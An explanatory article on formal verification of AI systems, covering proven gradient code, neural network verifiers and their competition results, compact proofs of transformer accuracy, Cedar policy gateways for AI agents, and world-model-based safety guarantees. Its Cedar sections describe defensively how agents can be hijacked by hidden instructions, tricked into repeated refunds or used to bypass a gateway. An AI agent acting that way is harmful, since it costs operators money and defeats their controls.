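Training changes each weight a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the network's error. The training code finds that direction by computing the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. If the code gets the gradient wrong, the network may still learn, but badly, and programmers may blame noisy data or a poor choice of model.

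*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presented Certigrad, a training system written in Lean with a proof that it computes gradients correctly. The paper introduces the method with the function log(1 + e^x), whose derivative is e^x/(1 + e^x). If a programmer writes 1/(1 + e^x) instead, a test at x = 0 still passes, because both formulas give 1/2 there. In an attempted proof, Lean applies the rules for derivatives and is left with the goal 1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), which is false for every x except 0. The right-hand side of this goal is the formula the programmer needed.

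Certigrad trains networks that make random choices as they run, so each gradient it computes is an estimate. The main theorem is that these estimates are right on average. The team began with a program that always returned zero and used the unfinished proof to work out what the program should do. They then wrote a faster version and found two mistakes while trying to prove it equivalent to the first. The proofs also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as the requirement that certain functions have a derivative.

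The researchers assumed standard facts about derivatives and integrals as axioms, at first leaving out some of the conditions to save work. This is risky because a false axiom can lead to a contradiction. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without requiring that x is not 0 leads to a proof that 0 = 1. When the researchers later corrected the axioms, they had to add two conditions to the theorem but did not have to change the program.

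On a standard set of handwritten digits, Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data than Google's TensorFlow. It reached this speed by leaving the matrix arithmetic to Eigen, a library that the team had not verified. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, whereas the running program uses rounded ones. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the terms. Selsam and colleagues regarded rounding as a separate, well-understood problem that further proofs could address.

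*TorchLean* (2026) presents a newer system for defining, training and verifying networks in Lean. The system translates each network into a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to run the network and to prove things about it. This prevents a tool from verifying a network slightly different from the one people use, such as one that treats the edges of an image differently. Other recent work in Lean includes *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026), on the same subject as Certigrad, and *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025), on two older kinds of network.

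Even correct training code can produce a bad network. If the training data labels stop signs as speed limit signs, the code will train the network to make the same mistake.

### A network with two units

A typical unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here is a network with one input and two units:

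```
y = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 - x)      for x between -1 and 1
```

Suppose the specification is that y is at most 3. A verifier has to establish this for infinitely many values of x at once.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of possible values at each step. If x is between −1 and 1, then x + 1 is between 0 and 2, and so is 1 − x. ReLU changes neither range, so their sum, y, is between 0 and 4. This is true but too weak to prove that y is at most 3. For y to reach 4, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it tracks only the ranges, not the fact that both units receive the same x.

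A better method is to keep the formulas. Neither unit's input is ever negative here, so both units stay active, meaning that ReLU passes their inputs through unchanged. So y = (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2 for every x in the range. Methods that carry ranges or formulas through a network layer by layer are called bound propagation.

Splitting the range of x in half also works. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 to 1 and the second gives 1 to 2, so y is between 1 and 3. The other half gives the same result, so interval arithmetic now proves that y is at most 3. With more inputs this takes much more computation, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million cases.

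Now let x run from −2 to 2. The first unit's input then runs from −1 to 3, so the unit is active for some values of x and off for others, and the same is true of the second unit. A verifier can consider each combination separately:

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Active | Off | 1 to 2 | x + 1, so 2 to 3 |
| Off | Active | −2 to −1 | 1 − x, so 2 to 3 |
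| Off | Off | None | Impossible |

In each case the network reduces to a linear formula, and together the cases prove that y is between 2 and 3. Each additional unit that can switch may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Many combinations are impossible, like the last one in the table, and many units can't switch within a small range of inputs. Even so, the number of remaining cases can still be enormous.

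Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by bounding each undecided unit between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is never above 3(z + 1)/4 and never below z. The upper lines for the two units add up to 3(x + 2)/4 + 3(2 − x)/4 = 3, and the lower lines add up to 2, so the sum of the two units is between 2 and 3. This proves the same result as the table, but without splitting into cases.

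The lines work perfectly in this tiny network, but in deeper ones the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate. If the resulting bound is too weak, the verifier splits one unit into its active and off cases, computes new lines for each, and repeats this as needed. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for networks with ReLU units, and used it on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the situation and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. Because there are so few inputs and each has a clear meaning, people can write useful specifications. A specification could require,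 for example, that a network never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

The original study covered ten properties. Checking one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. These networks are now a standard test for verifiers, with 186 combinations of network and property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per combination. The property held in 139 cases and failed in the other 47.

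The competition's main track had 3,373 such questions. Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It answered 94% of the questions, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Many verification questions about neural networks concern local robustness. Given an image that the network classifies correctly, the verifier must prove that the network gives the same answer for every image whose color values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount ε. The specification relies on a person's label for the original image and on the assumption that such small changes don't alter what it shows, so nobody has to write a formal definition of, for example, a stop sign. The proof covers only images very close to the labeled one.

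The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Plans the output of power stations | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plans break the grid's limits only slightly | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognizes objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
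| Recognizes traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photos in 200 categories | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifies photos (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same answer after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these properties are very narrow. In the camera benchmark, a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimeter. The traffic-sign results are also a concern, because for 36 of the 45 questions the tool found a slightly altered image that the network misclassified.

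α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGGNet-16, by far the largest network in the table. Difficulty depends heavily on how many units can switch on or off within the allowed range of inputs, and some of the VGGNet-16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The tool left 22 of 60 questions unanswered on a much harder benchmark of smaller networks.

Researchers had trained the networks in that harder benchmark to be provably robust, which lowers accuracy. One of them sorts small photos into ten categories. It labels 57% of the test photos correctly, but only 35% are both correctly labeled and provably safe against changes of up to 8 on the color scale of 0 to 255.

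The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These were image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas a large language model can have about a trillion. The classifiers' designers had also replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

### How far to trust a network verifier

In this competition, "proved" means that a tool reported a proof, not that a small checker accepted one. Vibecheck, which came second, is a verifier that two researchers had Claude write over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. That is an impressive result for AI-written code, but it comes from testing, and nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

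A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder, so the organizers included some questions with known answers. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. A puzzle might require that at least one of a, b and c be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise, so the puzzle's solutions are the inputs that make every such unit 0. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible, so some cases will probably always be hard.

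Rounding makes even counterexamples uncertain. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organizers made results repeatable by running each counterexample with a fixed version of the software. Near a limit, the answer may still change on other software. One competitor, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

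The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof assistant's kernel does. TorchLean already checks some results from outside tools in this way.

### Compact proofs of a transformer's accuracy

Local robustness concerns only the inputs close to a given one. Running a model on every possible input would prove how well it performs overall, but the number of inputs quickly makes this infeasible. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding how a model works makes a shorter proof possible.

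The researchers trained 151 small single-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them and compare its true accuracy with the lower bound that a shorter proof established. Each proof combines a general argument with a program that computes this bound from the model's weights. Running the program is part of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

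Examining the weights showed that the models use a simple method. A transformer computes how much attention to give each input, and these models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. They then copy the number that receives the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 25, 7. The proof checks only simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, and contain at most one other value, such as 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 25, 25, 7. If the model is right on all the relevant simple inputs, it must also be right on the original, because a mix of 12 and 25 can't interfere with the answer more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof then has to cover combinations of three values instead of four.

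Shorter proofs consider only two values at a time and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies in all. These are some of the averages across the 151 models:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three values | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
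| Combinations of two values | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, for a smaller reduction in length. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row.

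The weakest result in the table has the same cause as the failure of interval arithmetic on the two-unit network. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the proof needs its lowest possible value. Minimizing each part separately is quick, but it allows y to have different values in f and g, so the result can be lower than the true minimum. The correction averages g over z, which gives a function of y alone, and moves that function from the second part into the first. If g depends mostly on y, what remains in the second part is small, and minimizing it separately adds little error. The correction requires knowing what each part of the model depends on, and using that knowledge doubled the accuracy the proof could establish.

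Other parts of the model were hard to explain. Several of its matrices are close to very simple ones, with small, apparently random differences. In practice these differences mostly cancel out, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing useful. A model with many layers has many more places for such errors to build up, so this is a serious obstacle to using the method on large models.

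Later work applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn operations from abstract algebra. Its new explanation of how they work leads to shorter proofs that guarantee higher accuracy than those based on earlier explanations, which is evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally proves how one kind of layer contributes to modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Earlier studies had largely left that layer unexplained.

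In all of these studies, people had to work out a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model in terms of shared features. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The method gives useful bounds for some layers, but for the whole model the errors are so large that the bound is useless. So far, compact proofs are more useful for measuring how well researchers understand a network than for guaranteeing how a large one will behave.

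### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting code from a network and verifying that code instead of the network itself. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this on small recurrent networks. These networks read their input one item at a time and use a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as memory.

Their system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then looks for patterns in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS made a table of how each state and input led to the next state, found the shortest formulas that fit the table, and wrote them out in Python. In simplified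 form, the program is:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits c, d, lowest first:
    output 1 if an odd number of carry, c, d are 1, otherwise 0
    carry = 1 if at least two of carry, c, d are 1, otherwise 0
```

To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs 1, 1 and 1, 0, followed by 0, 0. It outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the method works for binary numbers of any length. A suitable invariant is that after i digits, the output so far plus the carry times 2^i equals the sum of the parts of the two numbers already read.

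This theorem is about the Python program. The network and the program agreed in tests, but nobody proved that they always agree. On much longer numbers, the network's hidden state might drift away from the four clusters. This doesn't matter if people run the program and discard the network.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. For example, it could not extract a program for finding the most frequent digit in a list. The researchers had left out any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The successful programs were short, and most did things programmers already knew how to do.

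Even if someone extracted readable code for an ability that nobody knows how to program, such as holding a conversation, they could not prove the code correct without first stating what it should do.

### No specification for a language model's conduct

The networks in these examples had exactly defined tasks. The largest of four numbers is unambiguous, and an aircraft's situation can be described with five numbers. A language model's input and output are text, so a specification of its behavior would have to state which outputs are acceptable for each input. Nobody has written such a specification for "honest" or "harmless" behavior.

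If a user asks a model whether a shop is open on Sunday and it answers yes, the truth of the answer depends on the shop's hours, which may not appear anywhere in the text. Its honesty also depends on whether the model had information to the contrary. A specification could require the output to agree with what the network internally represents as true, and in *Provably Safe AI* Tegmark mentions finding representations of true and false sentences inside language models. But the specification would have to define exactly which pattern of activity counts as representing a sentence as true, for every sentence the model might produce and not only those researchers have tested.

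Harm depends even more on circumstances. A list of cleaning products that produce poisonous gas when mixed is a useful warning to most people, but a few could use it to make the gas. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that participants shared no single definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context. In one of their examples, a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The report also notes that properties concerning meaning usually have no mathematical form that a verifier could use.

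The competition's language benchmark comes closest to formalizing meaning. One of its two networks recognizes when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning, such as misspellings and paraphrases. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The specification requires the network to give the right answer at every point in that box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

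The box only approximates the set of all sentences with a given meaning. It can leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated. It also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proofs cover only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

Developers could also train a second network to score how harmful a text is, and then try to prove that a language model's outputs always score low. The score would be exactly defined, so this claim could be stated as a theorem. But the second network would be the specification, and people can't read its weights to confirm that they capture what "harmful" means. If it gave a low score to a dangerous text, the language model could produce that text without violating the theorem.

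Some rules about text are easy to state exactly, such as a rule that a model must never output a particular password. But even this rule would allow the model to spell the password backwards. Enforcing the rule also doesn't require a proof about the model's billions of weights, because an ordinary program can search each output for the password and block any output that contains it.

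## Proven checks on what an AI agent may do

Ordinary programs carry out an AI agent's requests, so a check proven correct can limit what the agent does even though the model itself is unproven. Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds such checks with Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what.

AWS built Cedar for ordinary applications with many users, and in March 2026 made Cedar rules generally available for AI agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). When an agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment system, its request goes through a gateway that blocks everything the rules don't allow. The check sits outside the agent because the model may ignore its developers' instructions and follow ones that an attacker has hidden in a message it reads (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic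 workflows*). Having a person approve every action is safer, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action affects). It also has a context, which holds other facts such as the time or an amount of money. Here are two rules for a customer service agent, simplified from AWS's examples:

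```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.orderAgeInDays > 90 };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. A $300 refund on a week-old order matches only the permit rule, so Cedar allows it. A $600 refund on the same order matches neither rule, so Cedar denies it. A $300 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both rules, and Cedar denies it because of the forbid rule.

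Sometimes Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for example because the rule refers to an amount that the request doesn't contain. Cedar then skips that rule and applies the others. To prevent such errors, a program called the validator checks the rules against a list of the data that each kind of request should contain.

### What the Cedar team proved and what it tested

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean, about which they proved seven properties:

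- If any forbid rule matches, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit rule matches, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit rule matched it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
- Cedar saves time by skipping rules that can't apply, and this never changes the decision.
- A rule that the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.
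- Cedar always finishes.

The first three follow almost directly from the definition of a decision. The proof about the validator was much harder and, according to AWS, took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Lean's *Test "cedar"* shows that several independently written checkers accept Cedar's proofs, so a bug in Lean's own kernel is a minor worry here.

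AWS runs a separate version written in Rust, about ten times as long as the model. The team did not prove that the two versions agree. Instead, a testing program generates millions of random rules and requests every day, runs both versions on them and compares the decisions. Csmith tested compilers in a similar way, but here the Lean model supplies the expected answer.

These comparisons, together with random tests of the Rust code alone, found 21 bugs. Some were in the model, which at one point rejected a valid internet address, so the comparison tests the specification as well as the program. The tests also missed bugs. The Rust code once had a mistake in the operation that checks whether, for example, a user belongs to a group. No random input triggered it, and a theorem about the Lean model can't prevent a mistake that exists only in the Rust code.

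AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are all up to date, according to Lean's website. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against verifying the Rust code itself because the verification tools for Rust were too limited in 2024. That decision may be worth revisiting, since AI agents have now written thousands of proofs about the Rust code in Microsoft's encryption library.

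### Finding mistakes in the rules

Even a correct engine will enforce a badly written rule. AWS customers can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar, which makes mistakes likely. In one AWS example, a rule meant to permit refunds for gold or platinum customers uses "and" instead of "or". No customer is both, so the rule never permits a refund.

To catch this, a tool translates the rule into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a request that matches. If there is none, the tool reports the rule as useless. The tool can also compare old and new versions of a rule set. In another of AWS's examples, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition to the block that the order must exceed 200 items. The condition weakens the block, although it looks stricter, and an order of 73 items now gets the discount.

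*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct, although the solver must still be trusted. Once the shared parts were proven, modelling and verifying five such analyses took one work day. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

These analyses are good at finding rules that conflict or that match everything or nothing. They won't detect a limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, or a missing rule.

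### Twelve refunds of $500

Suppose a customer tricks the agent into requesting a $500 refund twelve times in one day. Each request obeys the $500 limit, so Cedar allows all twelve and the shop pays out $6,000. The engine has worked correctly and all seven theorems still hold. The policy is incomplete, because it limits each refund but not the total. The shop could add this rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
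when { context.refundedToday + context.amount > 500 };
```

For the first request, refundedToday is 0 and the sum is 500, so the new rule doesn't match and the refund goes through. For the second, the sum is 1,000 and Cedar denies the request.

Cedar can't calculate refundedToday because it keeps no record of earlier requests. Another program has to record the customer, amount and time of every refund, and add up the day's refunds before each decision. The gateway can run such a program before it calls Cedar and add the result to the context, as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes. The program and its records are then part of the trusted base, and Cedar's theorems don't cover them.

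If the records are unavailable and the program leaves out refundedToday, Cedar can't evaluate the new rule and ignores it. The old permit rule then allows all twelve refunds again. The validator doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that requests contain the data they should. Putting the limit on the total in the permit rule would be safer, because Cedar denies a request when it ignores the only permit rule.

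If the payment system accepts negative amounts, a "refund" of −$5,000 obeys both limits and lowers the day's total, which makes room for ten more refunds of $500. The permit rule should therefore also require a positive amount.

Finally, the agent might send all twelve requests at once. If the program looks up the total for each request before it has recorded any refunds, every lookup returns 0 and the shop still pays $6,000. The program has to check the total and record the new refund in a single step that no other request can interrupt. A bug like this, which depends on the timing of events, is called a race condition, and tests often miss it because the bad timing is rare.

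### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, described using formal methods to find such bugs. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize parts of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in a language called TLA+. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

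A TLA+ model lists the steps a system can take, without fixing their order. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of three computers that elect a leader. A checker examines all 38 states the system can reach and confirms that none has two leaders. If the rules are changed so that a computer can vote twice, the checker returns a six-step sequence that ends with two leaders. For the refunds, it would return a sequence in which two requests each read a total of 0 and the shop then pays both. The checker covers only systems of a fixed size, and with nine computers the election has more than a million states.

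Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs in the SDK were real and call the result good news, but they disagree with readers who concluded that a prompt can now verify a program. The proofs are about a description of the code that Claude wrote after reading it. If Claude left out an error case, the proofs would still pass.

In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that runs on several computers. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original paper on etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the TLA+ models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

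The theorem can also be wrong. In another of their examples, an AI model had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal statement was vacuously true and could be proved.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so their employer benefits if customers believe that a few prompts are not enough. Their argument is still sound, and Mészáros and colleagues, whose company is developing AI tools for verification, also warn that a TLA+ model is not the program. The 16 fixes are valuable even if Claude's description was inaccurate, because developers can confirm each bug in the real code. But claiming that no bugs remain would require evidence that the description matches the code. To get some evidence inexpensively, Tolmach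 and Klaus recommend running both on the same random inputs, as the Cedar team does.

### Properties worth proving in AI infrastructure

Cedar's check also works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. If the agent can run commands on a computer that stores the payment system's password, it can pay refunds without going through the gateway. Preventing such bypasses requires the kind of isolation that seL4 provides.

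Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on. Permission systems for agents came third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. They suggest trying to prove that:

- an agent, process or computer can't send more than a set amount of data to outside networks;
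- the parts of a shared system interact only through their specified interfaces;
- data moves between the computers in a data center only as the operators intend;
- agents that share a machine can pass information to each other only below a set rate;
- software that an AI has rewritten still behaves like the original and is as secure;
- the actual network and access settings match a short statement of what the operators want, such as which agents may communicate;
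- the logs of what agents did are complete and unaltered.

The first property, a proven limit on how much data can leave the data center, would slow the theft of a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If only one gigabyte a day could leave, stealing the model over the network would take nearly three years. The same limit would not protect a password, which is only a few bytes long.

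The list contains proposals rather than results, and some authors have a commercial interest in them. One co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that several recommendations, including formal verification, closely match the startup's products. Still, the properties are sensible targets because engineers can state most of them without defining harm.

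### Actions and content

Everything on that list concerns facts that computers can record, such as who sent a request, where data went and how many bytes it contained. Rules about an agent's actions can use such facts. But a message's truthfulness depends on its content, and nobody has a formal specification for truthfulness.

Rules can limit whom a shop's AI agent emails, how many emails it sends and which files it attaches. But an email that obeys all these rules could still promise a refund that the shop will never pay.

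A rule about an action may also rely on information that the model supplies. AWS's version of the 90-day rule calculates an order's age from a date in the tool's inputs, which AWS notes come from the model. If the model gives the wrong date, Cedar applies the rule correctly to that date and may allow a refund on an old order. A customer's gold or platinum status is more reliable, because it comes from the customer's login data, which the model can't change. The shop could also look up the order date in its own database, but no database can confirm a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken.

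The shop could also limit the agent to choosing from a set of fixed emails, with an ordinary program filling in the amount from the refund records. A message that the shop has refunded $40 would then be as reliable as those records. But the agent could no longer answer unusual questions in its own words, which is a major reason to use a language model.

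## Proofs about an AI system's effects on the physical world

A gateway can check what an AI agent asks to do, but the harm often comes later, when the request takes effect. Proving anything about those effects requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs based on the laws of physics. They later joined a larger group, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which also allows rougher models and guarantees that hold only with high probability. They call a system with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe".

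### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts:

```
World model:    takes a state of the world and an action,
                gives the possible next states and their probabilities
Specification:  takes an AI system and a world model,
                gives a number from 0 to 1
Verifier:       calculates that number, or a bound on it
```

For a delivery drone, the number might be the probability that it never hits anyone. The drone is allowed to fly if the verifier shows that this probability is high enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what counts as high enough, ideally through public deliberation.

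Sometimes nobody knows the exact probabilities. Suppose the drone is dangerous only in strong wind, and forecasters can say only that the chance of strong wind is between 1% and 5%. The world model then includes every probability in that range, and the verifier has to use the worst case, 5%. People can be modelled in a similar way. The model lists everything a pedestrian might do, without predicting which they will do, and the proof has to cover every possibility.

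The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves its output before the output is acted on. Tegmark and Omohundro's other plan, extracting readable code from the network, requires people to understand the AI system instead of its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the surroundings may be easier to understand. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

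The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of them:

| World model (levels 0 to 5) | Specification (levels 0 to 7) | Verifier (levels 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: None | 0: No quantitative guarantee |
| 1: A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 4: Fuzzing |
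| 3: Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 3: Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 8: Testing with a known bound on how much remains untested |
| 4: Models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | 6: Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 5: None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | 7: Everything people might want, in every situation | 10: The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

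Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give a strong guarantee. On this scale, the seL4 proof has a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification. One system can also combine levels, for instance by using an exact model of its sensors and a rough model of the people around it.

### When the world model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, given the world model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to an accident, so:

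```
chance of an accident  ≤  0.01 × 1  +  0.99 × 0.000001  =  0.01000099
```

The overall bound on the chance of an accident is about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the bound the verifier proved, because the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. Proving that accidents are impossible if the model is right would lower the overall bound only to exactly 1%. Cutting the chance of a wrong model to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.1%.

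People have to estimate the 1% figure from how well the model has predicted events so far, because no proof can establish it. That record is weak evidence of how well the model will predict situations that have never come up.

The estimate is even less reliable if the AI system searches for the best-looking action. Suppose the model wrongly rates 1% of possible actions as safe, and these actions also look unusually profitable. A random choice would pick one of them 1% of the time, but a system that looks for the most profitable action could pick one almost every time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications, known as Goodhart's law. A simple measure may track harm well under normal conditions and stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

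The risk also grows with time. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − 0.000001)^n. At one step per second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day and 37% after about eleven and a half days. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof then covers a shorter period, but the risks of successive periods still add up unless people use new observations to correct the model.

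### A power grid

Some physical systems are simple enough for a useful proof. European power grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when customers use more power than the generators supply. Here is a toy model, with invented numbers, in which x is the difference from 50 hertz:

```
next x  =  0.8 × x + d        with d between -0.05 and 0.05
```

A controller removes a fifth of the difference every second, and d is the effect of customers switching things on and off. The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

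As with binary search, the proof uses an invariant, which is that x is between −0.25 and 0.25. If that is true now, the next x is at most 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25 and, by the same reasoning, at least −0.25. A grid that starts in this range therefore stays in it forever, whatever customers do within the limits on d. If a neural network replaced the controller, someone would also have to prove that the network always makes a large enough correction.

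Suppose x is −0.25 and a power station fails, which makes d equal to −0.2. The next x is −0.4, which is impossible under the model. A monitoring program that compares measurements with the model would detect this and hand control to a simple backup, which might disconnect some customers. The frequency is still within the limit. But if the failure had been twice as large, x would have fallen to −0.6 and broken the limit before the monitor could react.

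Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both monitoring and a trustworthy backup, because switching the main system off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, can't turn off its controller on a motorway. Monitoring helps with errors in the model that show up before they do serious damage, so it works better for a slowly drifting grid than for a single irreversible action.

### A car and a chatbot

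Physics limits how far people near a car can move in a few seconds. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, and stops after 2.5 seconds. If no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second, none can cover more than 7.5 metres in that time. So if nobody is within 7.5 metres of the next 15 metres of the car's path, the car can stop before anyone gets in front of it, whatever they decide to do.

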